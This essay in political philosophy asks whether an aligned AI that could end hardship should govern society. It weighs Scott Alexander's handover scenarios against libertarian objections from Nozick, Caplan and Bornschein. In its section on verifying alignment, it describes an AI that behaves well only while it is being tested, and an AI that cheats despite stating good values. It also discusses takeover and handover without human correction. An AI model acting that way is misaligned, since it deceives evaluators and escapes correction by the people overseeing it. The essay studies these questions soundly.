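# Should an AI that could end human hardship govern society? The case for it and the libertarian objections

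## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Modern states tax their citizens and spend a large part of the money on pensions, schools, medical care and support for the poor. Most libertarians, who give individual liberty and property strong priority and allow the state few powers, think this is wrong, or at least that it does more harm than good. Many premises in the argument over this spending concern human providers, who cost money, make mistakes and tend to enjoy power. If artificial intelligence (AI) could supply food and medicine with hardly any human labour, some of those premises would no longer be true, though others might be. The question is which ones would still be true, and whether an AI that good at helping people should also have power over them.

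Hardship is still widespread. According to FAO's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026*, the yearly report of the UN's food agency and its partners, about 645 million people faced hunger in 2025, and some 2.7 billion could not afford a healthy diet. The hungry made up 7.8 per cent of the world's population, down from 8.6 per cent in 2022 (UN News, 2026). An estimated 4.6 billion people lack access to essential health services, according to WHO and World Bank figures reported in UHC Day's *Most countries make progress towards universal health coverage, but major challenges remain*. Conditions are improving without such an AI, but slowly. In the World Bank's *Tracking Universal Health Coverage* (2025), an index of health coverage that runs from 0 to 100 rises from 54 in 2000 to 71 in 2023, and on current trends it will reach only 74 by 2030. The AI should therefore be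 compared with slow progress, and anyone who would refuse its help on principle has to take into account the people who would go without food or medical care in the meantime.

The hypothetical AI is competent enough to diagnose illness, plan harvests and deliveries, and settle disputes better than the best people and institutions do now. It is also well-meaning, in the sense of being aligned, which means that it reliably pursues the goals and respects the limits it is meant to. Finally, it needs few resources from people, so the residual human cost (the labour, property or duties still required of people after the AI has done the work) is small, though not necessarily zero, since somebody may own the land it farms or the power station that supplies it. Such an AI could end hunger and untreated illness. It could also repair failures of cooperation, in which everyone loses because nobody can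 trust the rest to hold back, as when each boat overfishes a shared sea that all the crews would prefer to preserve.

Three things stay open: who owns the AI, whether anyone asked for it, and whether it can compel people to do what it decides.

The essayist Scott Alexander described a similar machine on his blog Astral Codex Ten in October 2026, during a dispute over handover. Handover is the deliberate transfer of control over society to AI systems in the belief that this serves human interests. Alexander's AI is a candidate for president that cannot lie, has no wants of its own and beats its human rivals on every measurable quality, and he asks his readers whether they would vote for it. He expects them to reject the hypothetical by insisting that the machine must have some hidden flaw, and they may well be right about any machine that anyone actually builds. Assuming for now that the AI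 is flawless is still useful, because it separates complaints about unreliable machines, which should be answered as such, from objections that no amount of engineering could remove.

### Provision, coordination and rule

"Letting AI take over" can mean several things. One is AI provision, in which an AI supplies goods or services but has no power to command anyone. For example, an AI might open a free clinic in a town. Anyone could use it, keep seeing a human doctor, or do neither.

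Later the local hospitals run short of scanner time, and the AI begins to assign appointments. One patient gets Tuesday and another waits until March. This is AI coordination, which covers matching people, settling disputes and arranging joint action. It is mild if patients can swap slots or book elsewhere, and strict if the hospitals turn away anybody who comes at a time the AI did not choose.

Then the AI calculates that yearly check-ups would save many lives, so it makes them compulsory and fines people who miss them. This is AI rule, because the AI is now making binding decisions for a society and enforcing them.

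A resident can consistently welcome the clinic and reject the fines. To accept the clinic, she only has to believe that it treats people well and doesn't harm those who stay out. To accept the way it allocates appointments, she also has to think the method is fair, or at least better than the old queue, because an hour on the scanner that goes to one patient cannot go to another. To accept the fines, she has to believe that the AI, or whoever switched the rule on, has a right to give orders to people who have harmed nobody. Skill at medicine is no evidence of that right, just as nobody would accept a brilliant doctor's cure rate as a defence for locking patients in until they agreed to a blood test.

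(The separation runs the other way too. An AI could operate the police and the courts and hand out nothing at all, which would be AI rule without any AI provision.)

The line between providing services and governing can blur in practice. A clinic that has replaced every human doctor for a hundred miles could make people obey by threatening to close, even without legal authority. Whether an AI that provides services is also governing therefore depends in part on whether people can realistically leave.

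The first stage, AI provision, already exists on a tiny scale, though it is a long way from ending untreated illness. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a one-year programme in which an AI examines people and prescribes medication without direct human oversight, but only for mild-to-moderate acne. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) counts pilots in the state involving AI systems from four companies, and two large health systems have signed on.

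### What libertarians believe

Libertarians disagree about many things, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, they share the view that individual freedom is the most important political value and coercion is its opposite. They hold that it is permissible to force people to respect each other's liberty, but not to serve the good of other members of society, or even their own good.

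The best-known argument for this conclusion starts from self-ownership, the principle that each person has the rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. An owner may use the thing, stop others from using it, and sell it, lend it or give it away. She does not lose it without her agreement, she can claim compensation from anyone who uses it without permission, and she may enforce these rights. If people own themselves in this way, boxing is permissible because the boxers agreed to be punched, while identical punches without agreement are assault.

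A harder implication of self-ownership is that Adam may not threaten Beth to make her help Carl, however badly Carl needs it. Beth may be behaving very badly by refusing, but even if she has a duty to help, others may not enforce it. Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) made academic philosophers take libertarianism seriously, put redistributive taxation morally on a par with forced labour for this kind of reason. The principle rules out forcing people to help, but it allows them to give help and to depend on it. Most libertarians also don't hold the principle in its strictest form, which would forbid a speck of one person's smoke from landing on another. The philosopher Eric Mack, for example, wants the theory to leave people some "elbow room".

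Libertarians usually state their position in terms of two kinds of rights. A negative right is a right that others refrain from something, such as assault or theft. A welfare right (or positive right) is a right to be provided with a good such as food or medical care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* gives the example of a man too sick to gather food. Nobody is stopping him, so his negative rights are intact, but he may still starve. A welfare right would oblige somebody to feed him. Libertarians typically deny that he has such a right, because until now the one obliged to provide the food has always been a person with rights of their own.

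Many philosophers disagree. Nicole Hassoun, in Cato Unbound's *Authority is Not the (Only) Problem*, argued that people have rights of both kinds. She starts from the libertarian concern with consent. People can consent to a government only if they can reason and plan, which they cannot do without adequate food, water and health care. A legitimate state therefore has to help everyone under its rules to secure these things.

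If negative rights are all that anyone may enforce, the state may do little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. A state limited to these functions is called a minimal state, or night-watchman state. It runs police, courts and an army. On the strict view, it may not support the poor out of taxes or even build public roads. Within the same tradition, anarcho-capitalists would abolish the state and buy protection on the market, while classical liberals may accept public goods and limited tax-funded welfare. "Minimal" describes what the state may do, not its size, since protecting everyone's rights could require an enormous bureaucracy.

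Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and calls himself a classical liberal, describes the state as a tragic necessity in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He thinks AI could one day perform enough of the state's core functions to allow new kinds of civilisation. This prospect intrigues him as a classical liberal, but he is also a conservative and finds it frightening.

Libertarians also differ in the grounds they give for their view, and this division probably matters most for what follows. Some argue from rights and hold that taking a person's labour or property without consent is wrong even if it does a great deal of good. Others argue from consequences. Richard Epstein, for example, defends libertarian legal rules because he thinks societies that adopt them do better, and he allows the state to take private property where that promotes the general welfare. Writers who follow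 the economist Friedrich Hayek argue that even a benevolent planner could not gather what millions of people know about their own circumstances.

Libertarians who argue from consequences and those who argue from rights can easily agree as long as the provider is a human government, but they may disagree if it is a machine. The argument from consequences relies on a forecast about how institutions perform, which a sufficiently capable machine could make false. Those who argue from rights will judge the machine by whether it takes anything from anyone or orders anyone about, regardless of its results.

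### How much help libertarians accept

Some libertarians support a safety net. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has collected libertarian arguments for a basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every citizen. Milton Friedman wanted government to guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living. He reasoned that private charity falls short because many people would gladly give to relieve poverty if they knew that everyone else was giving too. Hayek went further and called a guaranteed minimum income a necessary part of a large modern society. Zwolinski adds that much existing property descends from old thefts, for which a basic income might be rough compensation. He also likes that cash lets poor people decide what they need, and that the scheme would be simple enough for a computer, more or less, to administer.

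Left-libertarians reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They accept self-ownership but hold that land, minerals and other natural resources belong to everyone in some equal way, so anyone who claims more than their share owes the others a payment.

Others remain unconvinced by the case for a basic income. The philosopher Michael Huemer, responding to Zwolinski in the online debate journal Cato Unbound in August 2014, agreed that a basic income would be less bad than the existing system but still thought it probably impermissible. A man who funded a basic income for his street by threatening to imprison his neighbours would be a criminal, and Huemer denies that governments have any special authority that makes the same conduct acceptable. In *Debatable* (2026), Ryan Bourne objects on more practical grounds to Elon Musk's call for a "universal high income". He says it seems fruitless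 to debate an unaffordable entitlement as the cure for mass unemployment that has not arrived.

In March 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan restated the standard case against the welfare state on the blog Econlib, and his restatement shows how much these positions differ. He had noticed fellow libertarians warming to Danish social policy, so he listed twelve theses, in three groups of increasing severity, and asked which ones they had stopped believing.

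The "soft-core" theses don't depend on unusual moral views. Taxing everyone to help everyone is pointless, yet most social spending goes to universal programmes such as public pensions and schools. Benefits discourage work, planning and saving, and the taxes that pay for them discourage everybody a little. Because helping people sounds good, governments keep programmes that cost more than they are worth.

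Caplan's "medium-core" theses begin by conceding that there is a plausible moral case for helping people who are absolutely poor through no fault of their own. Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, has a credible excuse for stealing bread to feed his sister's child, and a government that taxes strangers to feed the boy has the same excuse. That excuse would not cover taking a smartphone for him. Caplan thinks that few people in rich countries meet both conditions, and that welfare states probably make world poverty worse by giving voters a reason to keep out migrants who are far poorer.

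In the "hard-core" theses, Caplan resolves every doubtful case in favour of the taxpayer. Readers who commented on the post seem right to object that some doubt always remains, so this rule alone would abolish every programme. Caplan wants private charity tried first, and would test whether it is adequate by ending the public programmes. In the last thesis, he considers the strongest case for compulsory aid, in which the recipient is blameless and destitute and the aid has no bad effect on anyone's incentives. He argues that even then it is debatable whether strangers are obliged to help, and that nobody should coerce dissenters on debatable grounds.

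That final case is close to the AI hypothetical, but Caplan removes only the bad incentives and still has taxpayers pay for the aid, while the hypothetical removes most of the tax burden too. A person could therefore accept all twelve theses and still be undecided about the free clinic. Because Caplan's target was the tax-funded welfare state, the theses also don't cover how much a planner knows or the risk that a provider begins to manage the lives of the people it feeds. Those worries are addressed elsewhere in the libertarian tradition.

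### Six separate objections

Taken apart, the libertarian case against a provider state contains at least these claims:

1. Helping some people costs others labour or money that they never agreed to give.
2. No central planner, however kind, knows enough about people's scattered circumstances and wishes to direct a society well.
3. People who get what they need without effort come to depend on the provider, and stop working, planning and looking after themselves.
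4. A provider that cares about people's good will slide into paternalism, which is interference with their choices, without consent, for that same good.
5. Power that nobody can check is dangerous, and perhaps makes people unfree even while it treats them kindly.
6. Nobody may rule people who have not consented, no matter how well the ruling goes.

These claims are logically independent. An AI that grew food on unclaimed land with its own robots would take nobody's labour, but it could still order people to eat a healthy diet. An AI that everyone had voted for might know very little about what they wanted. A small charity can make its clients dependent on it without having enough power to need checks.

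The objections differ on whether the AI's good intentions help. Good intentions make no difference to the complaint about cost, because people pay the same whatever the AI intends. They may make the complaint about paternalism worse. In *Would you prefer the money-crazed or the power-mad?*, written for the free-market Adam Smith Institute, Tim Worstall says he would rather see the new powers of AI in the hands of people who want yachts than of people who want to improve everyone. He quotes C. S. Lewis's argument that a robber baron may at some point have had enough, whereas those who torment us for our own good have the approval of their conscience and never need to stop.

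## The case for letting a benevolent AI govern

Worstall would keep power away from anyone who wants to improve other people. Scott Alexander is less troubled by such rulers if they are machines whose good intentions are real. "Against Against Handover", his essay with the AI presidential candidate, defends putting aligned AI systems in control. He begins by distinguishing handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of Earth even at the expense of human interests. He thinks successionism is very bad and complains that its critics lump him in with it.

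If AI rule turned out to make people worse off, someone who supports handover would want to end it (if that were still possible), while a successionist would want it to continue.

In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis that treats humans as a step on the way to machines. Teslo has also overheard people in San Francisco say that human extinction would be fine if something better came next. She thinks this successionist position is rare, but she finds support for handing control to AI alarmingly common, including among people who work hard to keep humanity alive.

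Alexander writes as an essayist and doesn't number his premises. Set out step by step, the argument for AI rule goes roughly like this:

1. The state exists to serve individuals.
2. A service should go to whoever performs it best.
3. An aligned AI would perform the state's services best.
4. People can establish that a particular AI is aligned.
5. Nothing of greater weight is lost by handing over.

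If all five premises are true, that AI should govern. Most of the libertarian objections are to the fifth premise, but the first four also have problems.

### The state as a service provider

Alexander suspects that AI rule sounds wrong because people still half believe in a nationalist picture of the state, in which the state is the highest expression of a people's life and its leader should be one of them. He prefers the liberal picture, in which the state exists to help individuals pursue their goals by providing such things as coordination, public order and redistribution. He argues that nobody will object to robots collecting the rubbish if they do it more safely and leave the streets cleaner, and he sees no reason to object to robot legislators if they legislate better. He also likens AI rulers to the robot servants found in every utopia, since presidents already call themselves public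 servants.

Libertarians should find the first premise easy to accept, because they have long thought of the state as something like a hired guard. They would object to some of the services on the list, though, as Nozick would have objected to redistribution, whoever performed it. Alexander's argument is about who should do the state's work, and it leaves open what that work is. A libertarian and a social democrat could therefore accept all five premises and still disagree, as they do now, about whether to have a night-watchman state or a welfare state.

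The contrast between nationalists and liberals also leaves out many people. Teslo fears that humans will be kept in comfort but no longer decide the direction of their civilisation, which has nothing to do with wanting a leader of one's own ethnic group. She thinks people should govern themselves. So does Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who has rejected government by AI, arguing that self-determination should never be sacrificed for efficiency. Self-government would be a strange thing to count among the state's services under the first premise, since nobody else can do it for you. It seems better to read that premise as saying only that serving individuals is a large part of what the state is for, and to weigh the loss of self-government under the fifth.

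The second premise is reasonable for rubbish collection. If the robots do badly, the street smells for a week and the council finds another contractor, so nobody has to be certain about them in advance. But a contractor that governed would control the army and the courts. It might be impossible to dismiss, and some of its mistakes would be permanent. The same objection would apply to a brilliant human general who asked to command the army for life. "Best" therefore has to cover how badly the provider could fail and whether anyone could remove it afterwards, as well as how it performs on a normal day.

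### Why human rulers might become more dangerous

Alexander's reply to this would probably be that human rulers are about to become impossible to dismiss too.

At present, he argues, officials who secretly want to be tyrants can't seize power because they need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and most workers and soldiers believe in democracy. A president who ordered troops to close the legislature couldn't be sure they would obey. Once AI replaces both groups, he could be sure of obedience. A small group could then take over, and it might well consist of elected officials. With sufficiently advanced technology they could also keep power forever, so the defenders of freedom would have to stop every attempt.

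Spreading control over several people doesn't reassure Alexander. If the military AIs obeyed an order only when the President, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all approved it, those officials could conspire to share the world between them. A majority of all voters could approve each order personally, using cryptographic keys, but he doubts anyone will set this up. His own first proposal is an army of AIs aligned to democracy itself instead of to any person or group. He admits this is already a kind of handover, though he thinks we have handed ourselves over to our soldiers in much the same way.

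People with a much gloomier view of AI companies share the worry. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that six researchers published in July 2026, deals with superintelligence, AI that is smarter than humans in every way. The group expects that even if the companies manage to align such systems, a handful of people, or possibly one, would control the world's only army of them for some months. It suspects that the heads of the leading companies understand this and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil.

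This is a good argument against giving anyone a perfectly obedient robot army, but a weaker one for AI rule. Soldiers can help block a coup by refusing to take part, and they don't need to govern to do that. An AI army that would refuse in the same way would restore roughly the protection that exists today, and people could still handle all the ordinary business of government.

People would also have to train the AIs to support democracy and check that training. If a small group could seize power through the chain of command, it could perhaps also do so by secretly changing the AIs' values before they start governing. A handover would therefore require a period when a few humans hold the power it is meant to keep from them.

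### An AI on the ballot

Alexander points out that even with the army safe, the same politicians would still make the laws. In his second vision, "President Claude", he imagines elections in which ruthless candidates scare voters with AI-made propaganda, give most of the future's wealth to their friends, and keep everyone else quiet with handouts and entertainment. It would then be tempting to let the honest machines make the laws as well. The smallest change that would allow this is a constitutional amendment letting an AI run for president.

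So he puts five names on the 2028 ballot: JD Vance, Marco Rubio, Gavin Newsom, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and a perfectly aligned Claude 10, an imaginary descendant of Anthropic's Claude models. Claude 10 is honest, has no wants of its own, knows its weaknesses and asks wiser people for help. It has thought carefully about when to follow its own conscience and when to defer to the public, and its policies are closer to yours than any other candidate's.

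Alexander offers several reasons to vote for Claude 10. White Americans who chose Barack Obama in 2008 evidently didn't need a president who looked like them. Presumably they wanted competence, judgement and decency, and Claude 10 has more of all three. Kant called human character crooked timber, but people have built machines that cut timber almost perfectly straight, so an artificial mind might lack the familiar human failings. Alexander also thinks that turning Claude 10 down would do harm, because better politicians would have saved lives, lifted people out of poverty and prevented crimes, and fifty more years of political decline at the recent rate would probably end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation.

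It's hard to deny that a voter in this position has a strong reason to choose the AI. But the AI can't be the candidate closest to every voter's views. Suppose Ann wants a tax rate of 20 per cent and Bob wants 60, and two of the human candidates propose 25 and 55. The AI must propose a rate between 15 and 25 to be closer to Ann than any rival, and between 55 and 65 to be closer to Bob. No single rate meets both conditions, and the AI can't promise each of them a different rate because it cannot lie. Alexander can stipulate that Claude 10 agrees with the reader, but not that it agrees with everyone it would govern as president.

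The third premise is therefore much easier to accept for the parts of government whose aims people already agree on, such as catching murderers or preventing overfishing. Setting aside Hayek's doubts about planners, an AI of this kind would do better at these almost by definition. But when people disagree about the aim, it isn't obvious what performing the service best would mean.

One answer is that a sufficiently thoughtful AI would also be better at choosing aims. The research group Forethought has published a similar argument for handing off to AIs that reflect seriously about ethics. If some things are objectively valuable, then on most views people ought to pursue them even when they would prefer something else, and a wise AI is more likely to find out what they are. If nothing is objectively valuable, the AI has no alien moral truths to discover, and its reflection will produce an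 improved version of human values.

The second half of this seems too quick. Ann's values and Bob's values might both improve on reflection and still differ, so an AI acting on "human values" would have to decide whose. The first half depends on people being able to tell whether a machine reasons well about ethics, which some of Forethought's readers doubt. One would not trust an AI's moral reasoning until the AI had shown virtue while facing real pain and possible extinction, and distrusts people who have led sheltered lives for the same reason. Another replied that people's intuitions about the stakes tend to be biased and are just as often nonsense.

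Alexander also compares Claude 10 with politicians working alone. A stronger alternative would be a human president with Claude 10 as an adviser. Voters would get most of the AI's competence and keep a human in office. They would lose the benefit of any good advice the president ignored, which could be a great deal if the president were corrupt. This arrangement may also be slower. In *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that OpenAI published, Dean Ball describes without enthusiasm how companies would come under pressure to remove human managers who only slow things down. Governments usually don't face such competition, although they would in a war.

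### From a president to a god

President Claude would still have a constitution to follow and a term of office, and presumably a legislature and courts that could stop it. Alexander's list of visions also includes a parliament of personal AI representatives and an AI night watchman. Teslo takes his favourite to be the fifth, which he calls "God".

In this scenario, humans build a godlike AI and satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", as Teslo quotes him, and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Nobody would run against it or review its work. People would have no reason to want either if the AI were as aligned as they believed, but they would have no way to act if they were wrong. The case depends almost entirely on people being able to satisfy themselves that the AI is aligned,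 and Teslo says in passing that she can't see how anyone ever could.

Some critics think the whole picture is a mistake. *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that once people ask whether the machine gods will be good or evil, they throw away most of the information they need to deal with AI as it is, and it cites *AI 2040* as an example. The essay is surely right that nobody should plan for next year by imagining a god. Its objection is weaker against Alexander, because he openly calls his topic speculative and asks what people should do if a godlike AI exists.

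*AI 2040* describes how a society might get there with some caution. It recommends its plan as the least bad found so far and does not expect it to happen by itself. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander's essay on the scenario, calls it a wish list and a positive vision. The Japanese technology site ITmedia summarises the sequence of events in *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, and most other countries soon join them. Until 2035 they keep AI at about the level of the best human experts. AI and robots take over roughly 85 per cent of the work, and the US government pays each citizen a dividend of around a million dollars a year. The limit stays in place for the next few years while researchers learn to train honest and altruistic AIs reliably and to verify the results. Governments wait until after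 2040 to relax the limits and move towards giving AI control of infrastructure and the armed forces, and they do so only if the checks go well.

In this scenario, the million-dollar dividend arrives about five years before the handover, while humans are still in charge and AI is no smarter than a very good human expert. If that is even roughly plausible, ending poverty doesn't require AI rule, and supporters of AI rule have to point to some further benefit, such as safety from human tyrants or better decisions about the distant future.

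Readers on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, raised hard moral questions about *AI 2040*. One of its authors replied that by that stage people should mostly be handing off to the AIs, which might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all such problems. The author agreed that such philosophical skill may be very hard to produce, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

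People in this field also use "handoff" for something much smaller than AI rule. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the least capable AI that would qualify for a handoff as one that could automate AI research and ongoing technical safety work, though it finds the roadmap's reasons for stopping at that level rather fuzzy. That is a research job, even if a very important one. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise considers deferring to AIs that some group of humans or some human process can still correct. Someone could support handoffs of this kind and be horrified by the fifth vision, which has no provision for correction.

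### Whether anyone can tell that an AI is aligned

The hypothetical assumes that the AI means well, but real voters would need evidence of this, and people close to the technology doubt that anyone yet knows how to produce that evidence. The AI Futures Project thinks the industry has nothing close to an adequate plan for controlling superintelligent AI. Amodei warns that people may not be able to trust an AI system's own work on alignment.

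A good safety record might not help much. For example, inspectors might conclude that an AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause one.

That would be fairly reassuring about the AI the inspectors examined, but it would give almost no support to the fourth premise. An AI that runs a country has to be extremely capable, so their main reason would not apply to it.

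Asking an AI about its values also has a weakness. The AI might say that cheating people is wrong when asked about cheating in general, but still cheat a stranger to finish a task.

If asked what is right, Claude 10 would answer correctly and presumably eloquently, but its answer would not show what it was going to do. This matters for anyone choosing a ruler, because election campaigns consist almost entirely of asking candidates what they think is right.

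Watching how the AI behaves in a trial would be a better test of its values than asking it. But an AI that does well may have good values, or it may only behave well when it believes someone is examining it. The result alone can't settle which, and an AI of the second kind might behave differently in office, once the trial is over.

None of this proves that checking an AI's values is impossible. Jack Despain Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, thinks perfect alignment is impossible because even a single person is a coalition of competing wills, with no unified set of wishes for a machine to be aligned with. He may be right about the psychology, but Alexander's voter could answer that the AI doesn't have to match anyone's will perfectly to be a better president than the alternatives. A doctor can serve a patient well even if the patient wants both to quit smoking and to have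 a cigarette. Zhou's objection is stronger against the fifth vision, where the machine's way of resolving those conflicts would be final, because he says a permanent peace between competing wills means permanent losers, who are right to reject it.

Nobody can verify the benevolence of a human candidate. Constitutions deal with this by assuming that some officials will be bad and limiting what they can do. An AI president under the same limits might need only somewhat better evidence in its favour than a human one does, if the limits would hold against something much cleverer than the people enforcing them.

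Checking one AI would not be enough, because better ones will replace it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines a solution in terms of systems at a given level of capability and says it would not put people in a position to build more powerful ones safely. *AI 2040* relies on AIs to check their successors. Redwood Research hopes that a correctable AI would help people keep the next generation correctable, so that errors shrink over time. It adds that wisdom and competence would have to improve along with obedience, since an AI could accept every correction and still make a catastrophically bad choice. In early November 2026 Anthropic said that it did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, so the company is a long way from being able to recommend Claude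 to govern a society.

### The lack of a better plan

Another argument for handover requires much less confidence in AI. In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, reviewed the proposed alternatives and concluded that each one either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He dislikes handover, calling it deeply unwanted, and thinks that most AI companies know this but have nothing better to offer, so they talk vaguely about doing something democratic and hope that somebody will work out the details.

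Mowshowitz discusses a proposal from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control and to use aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz admires the effort. But the plan would need a cap on the speed of AI progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

A little arithmetic shows how the lack of alternatives affects the evidence that a handover would need. Let A be how well things go under an aligned AI, M how well they go under a misaligned one, and H how well they go under human government. If p is the probability that the AI is aligned, handover does better on average when

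p > (H − M) / (A − M).

Suppose that A is 100, H is 60 and M is 0. People should then hand over power only if they are more than 60 per cent sure that the AI is aligned. If Alexander is right that human government becomes very dangerous once robots do the work and the fighting, H might fall to 20. The threshold would then fall to 20 per cent, and people might reasonably hand power to an AI that they think is probably misaligned. Suppose instead that H is still 60 but voters could remove a bad AI before it did the most harm, which raises M to 40. The threshold is then about 33 per cent, so people need much less evidence that an AI is aligned if they can remove it from office.

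(The numbers are invented. Someone who thinks that self-government shouldn't be traded against other goods will reject the whole calculation, and the fifth premise is the place to have that argument.)

Mowshowitz's argument relies on H being small, which it is only if superintelligence is coming anyway. If people can choose not to build it, human government continues without the new dangers and H goes back up. One employee of a large AI company told Teslo that a benevolent AI ruler wasn't his preferred outcome, but that superintelligence could no longer be stopped and he saw no other option once it arrived. That sounds more like resignation than an argument for AI rule, and it is odd coming from someone who is helping to build superintelligence. *AI 2040* clearly assumes that governments could delay superintelligence by a decade. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*,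 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, says that humans are more likely than not to lose control in the current race, and he wants the process to stay reversible for as long as possible. Carlsmith points out that there may be ways to get the benefits of superintelligence safely without building superintelligent agents.

It is hard to say how many people in the field accept a handover. According to the technology writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Her estimate is an impression, not a survey result, and she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published it. "Some version" also includes both people who would welcome an AI ruler and people who merely expect one and fear extinction more.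 Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, omits some of these qualifications and reports the figure as the share of the AI safety community that supports handover.

Williams also says that the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. People who dislike handover in the abstract might still vote for a candidate as appealing as Claude 10. If they didn't, it would lose the election that Alexander imagines, and its supporters would have to decide whether to accept the result.

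## The objection that welfare forces others to work or pay

Whether a human or an AI governs, someone has to staff hospitals and pay for them. Libertarians object that the welfare state forces people to do this without their consent. They oppose forced work, arguing that no one should have to become a nurse because strangers are ill, and they also oppose forced payment. The two objections are hard to separate when nurses are human, because most of the money pays for someone's work, but fairly easy to separate when machines do the nursing.

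### From a right to care to a duty to work

In *An Argument Against Welfare Rights* (2023), Peter Bornschein imagines that most Americans who work in farming, health care and education quit their jobs. Food runs short and patients go untreated. If people have welfare rights, the workers seem to have violated them by leaving. Quitting was then wrong, and if too few people remain in these jobs, others have a duty to take them. Since governments may usually enforce rights, the government could order doctors back to work and conscript more people if there were still too few.

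Bornschein cites estimates that in 2019 the world needed about 6.4 million more doctors and 30.6 million more nurses and midwives, over half of them in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. Many doctors from these regions move to rich countries. Hardly anyone thinks that a Nigerian doctor who takes a job in London violates the rights of patients in Lagos, or that Nigeria may stop her from leaving. Bornschein thinks that people who believe in welfare rights are committed to very similar claims.

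To get from the right to the duty, he uses what he calls the modest correlativity thesis. If A has a right to something, then someone has a duty to make sure that A gets it when that is feasible. The thesis is modest partly because it doesn't specify who has the duty, so a drowning man may have a right to help even though no particular bather owes it to him. The duty is also only "pro tanto", meaning that weightier considerations can override it, though not easily. The thesis is hard to reject, because a right to medical care would be empty if nobody had to do anything about it even when they could.

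Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People have a right to medical care.
2. If people have a right to something, someone has a duty to make sure they get it where that is feasible.
3. Medical care exists only if enough people work as doctors and nurses.
4. So when there are too few, some people have a duty to become doctors or nurses.
5. Governments may enforce the duties that go with welfare rights, unless something weightier counts against it.
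6. So governments may force people to become doctors or nurses.

Bornschein finds both the duty and the forced labour unacceptable, and therefore rejects the right. He accepts that people may have a duty to make small sacrifices, such as giving a stranger CPR or donating to charity, but a career is a far larger sacrifice. He deliberately leaves taxes out of the argument because, he says, no amount of money will treat a patient if nobody is willing to take it and do the work.

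In practice, some people are usually willing to nurse for a wage. As long as enough are, a society can satisfy the right by paying them, and the duty to become a nurse stays hypothetical. Bornschein can answer that the right would still permit conscription if wages attracted no one, and that this is bad enough. How convincing this is probably depends on how heavily a remote possibility should count against a principle.

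Some defenders of welfare rights say that these rights can't impose unreasonable burdens and that people must stay free to choose their occupation. He replies that they can't promise this and also promise everyone medical care, because the care might require such a burden. Others assign the duty to governments. He answers that a government acts through the people who work for it, and where no health service exists, somebody has to create and staff one.

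The philosopher Henry Shue raises a more awkward problem. A right not to be assaulted is worth little without police officers and judges, and people have to do those jobs too. If it is unreasonable to demand that anyone become a nurse, it is presumably unreasonable to demand that anyone become a police officer, and the right to physical security then seems to fail for the same reason as the right to medical care. Bornschein answers that a right not to be attacked differs from a right to protection against attackers. Everyone can respect the right not to be attacked by leaving other people alone, even if nobody joins the police. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick drew the same distinction and thought that people who want protection must mostly buy it.

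This answer is consistent. But if nobody has a duty to join the police, then by the modest correlativity thesis nobody has a right to police protection either, and many people who want a minimal state want it precisely because they think the poor have that right.

The philosophers Lucas Stanczyk and Brian Berkey accept much of Bornschein's reasoning, including that three claims can't all be true: people do no injustice by choosing whatever job they like, it is unjust to assign jobs by force except where liberties are at risk, and justice requires society to provide people with more than their liberties. Stanczyk gives up the ban on assigning jobs, Berkey the claim about choosing jobs, and Bornschein the requirement to provide more than liberties. Bornschein argues against Stanczyk that anyone who would force people to do gruelling medical work can no longer condemn the Soviet Gulag simply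 for forcing people to work in horrific conditions. He argues against Berkey that if nursing were a duty of justice, nurses would have no right to ask for wages, because nobody should have to pay a person to respect other people's rights.

### Taxes and hours of work

In the chapter *Distributive Justice*, Nozick (1974) explains why he compares taxes on wages with forced labour. He argues that taking the earnings of five hours' work is like making a person work five hours for someone else's purposes. Most people would object if the state made everyone work five extra hours a week for the needy. A tax leaves people more choice about what work they do, but Nozick doesn't think this makes it different in kind, since a forced-labour scheme could also let people choose between two tasks, or among twenty.

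Nozick compares a man who likes sunsets with a man who likes films. Sunsets are free, so the first man can stop work early to watch one. The film-goer has to work longer to buy a ticket, and the state taxes what he earns. Nozick asks why the state may seize the film-goer's ticket money to help the poor if it may not seize the sunset-watcher's leisure for the same purpose. He concludes that people who have an enforceable claim on your work have become part owners of you.

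The philosopher Peter Vallentyne is sympathetic to self-ownership but thinks this goes wrong. Vallentyne (2012), in *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, points out that an income tax only charges people who choose to work, and that they can usually choose when, where and how much. The rich needn't work at all. (Nozick left open whether he meant that taxation is a kind of forced labour or only that it has the same moral problems, and this reply works only against the first reading.)

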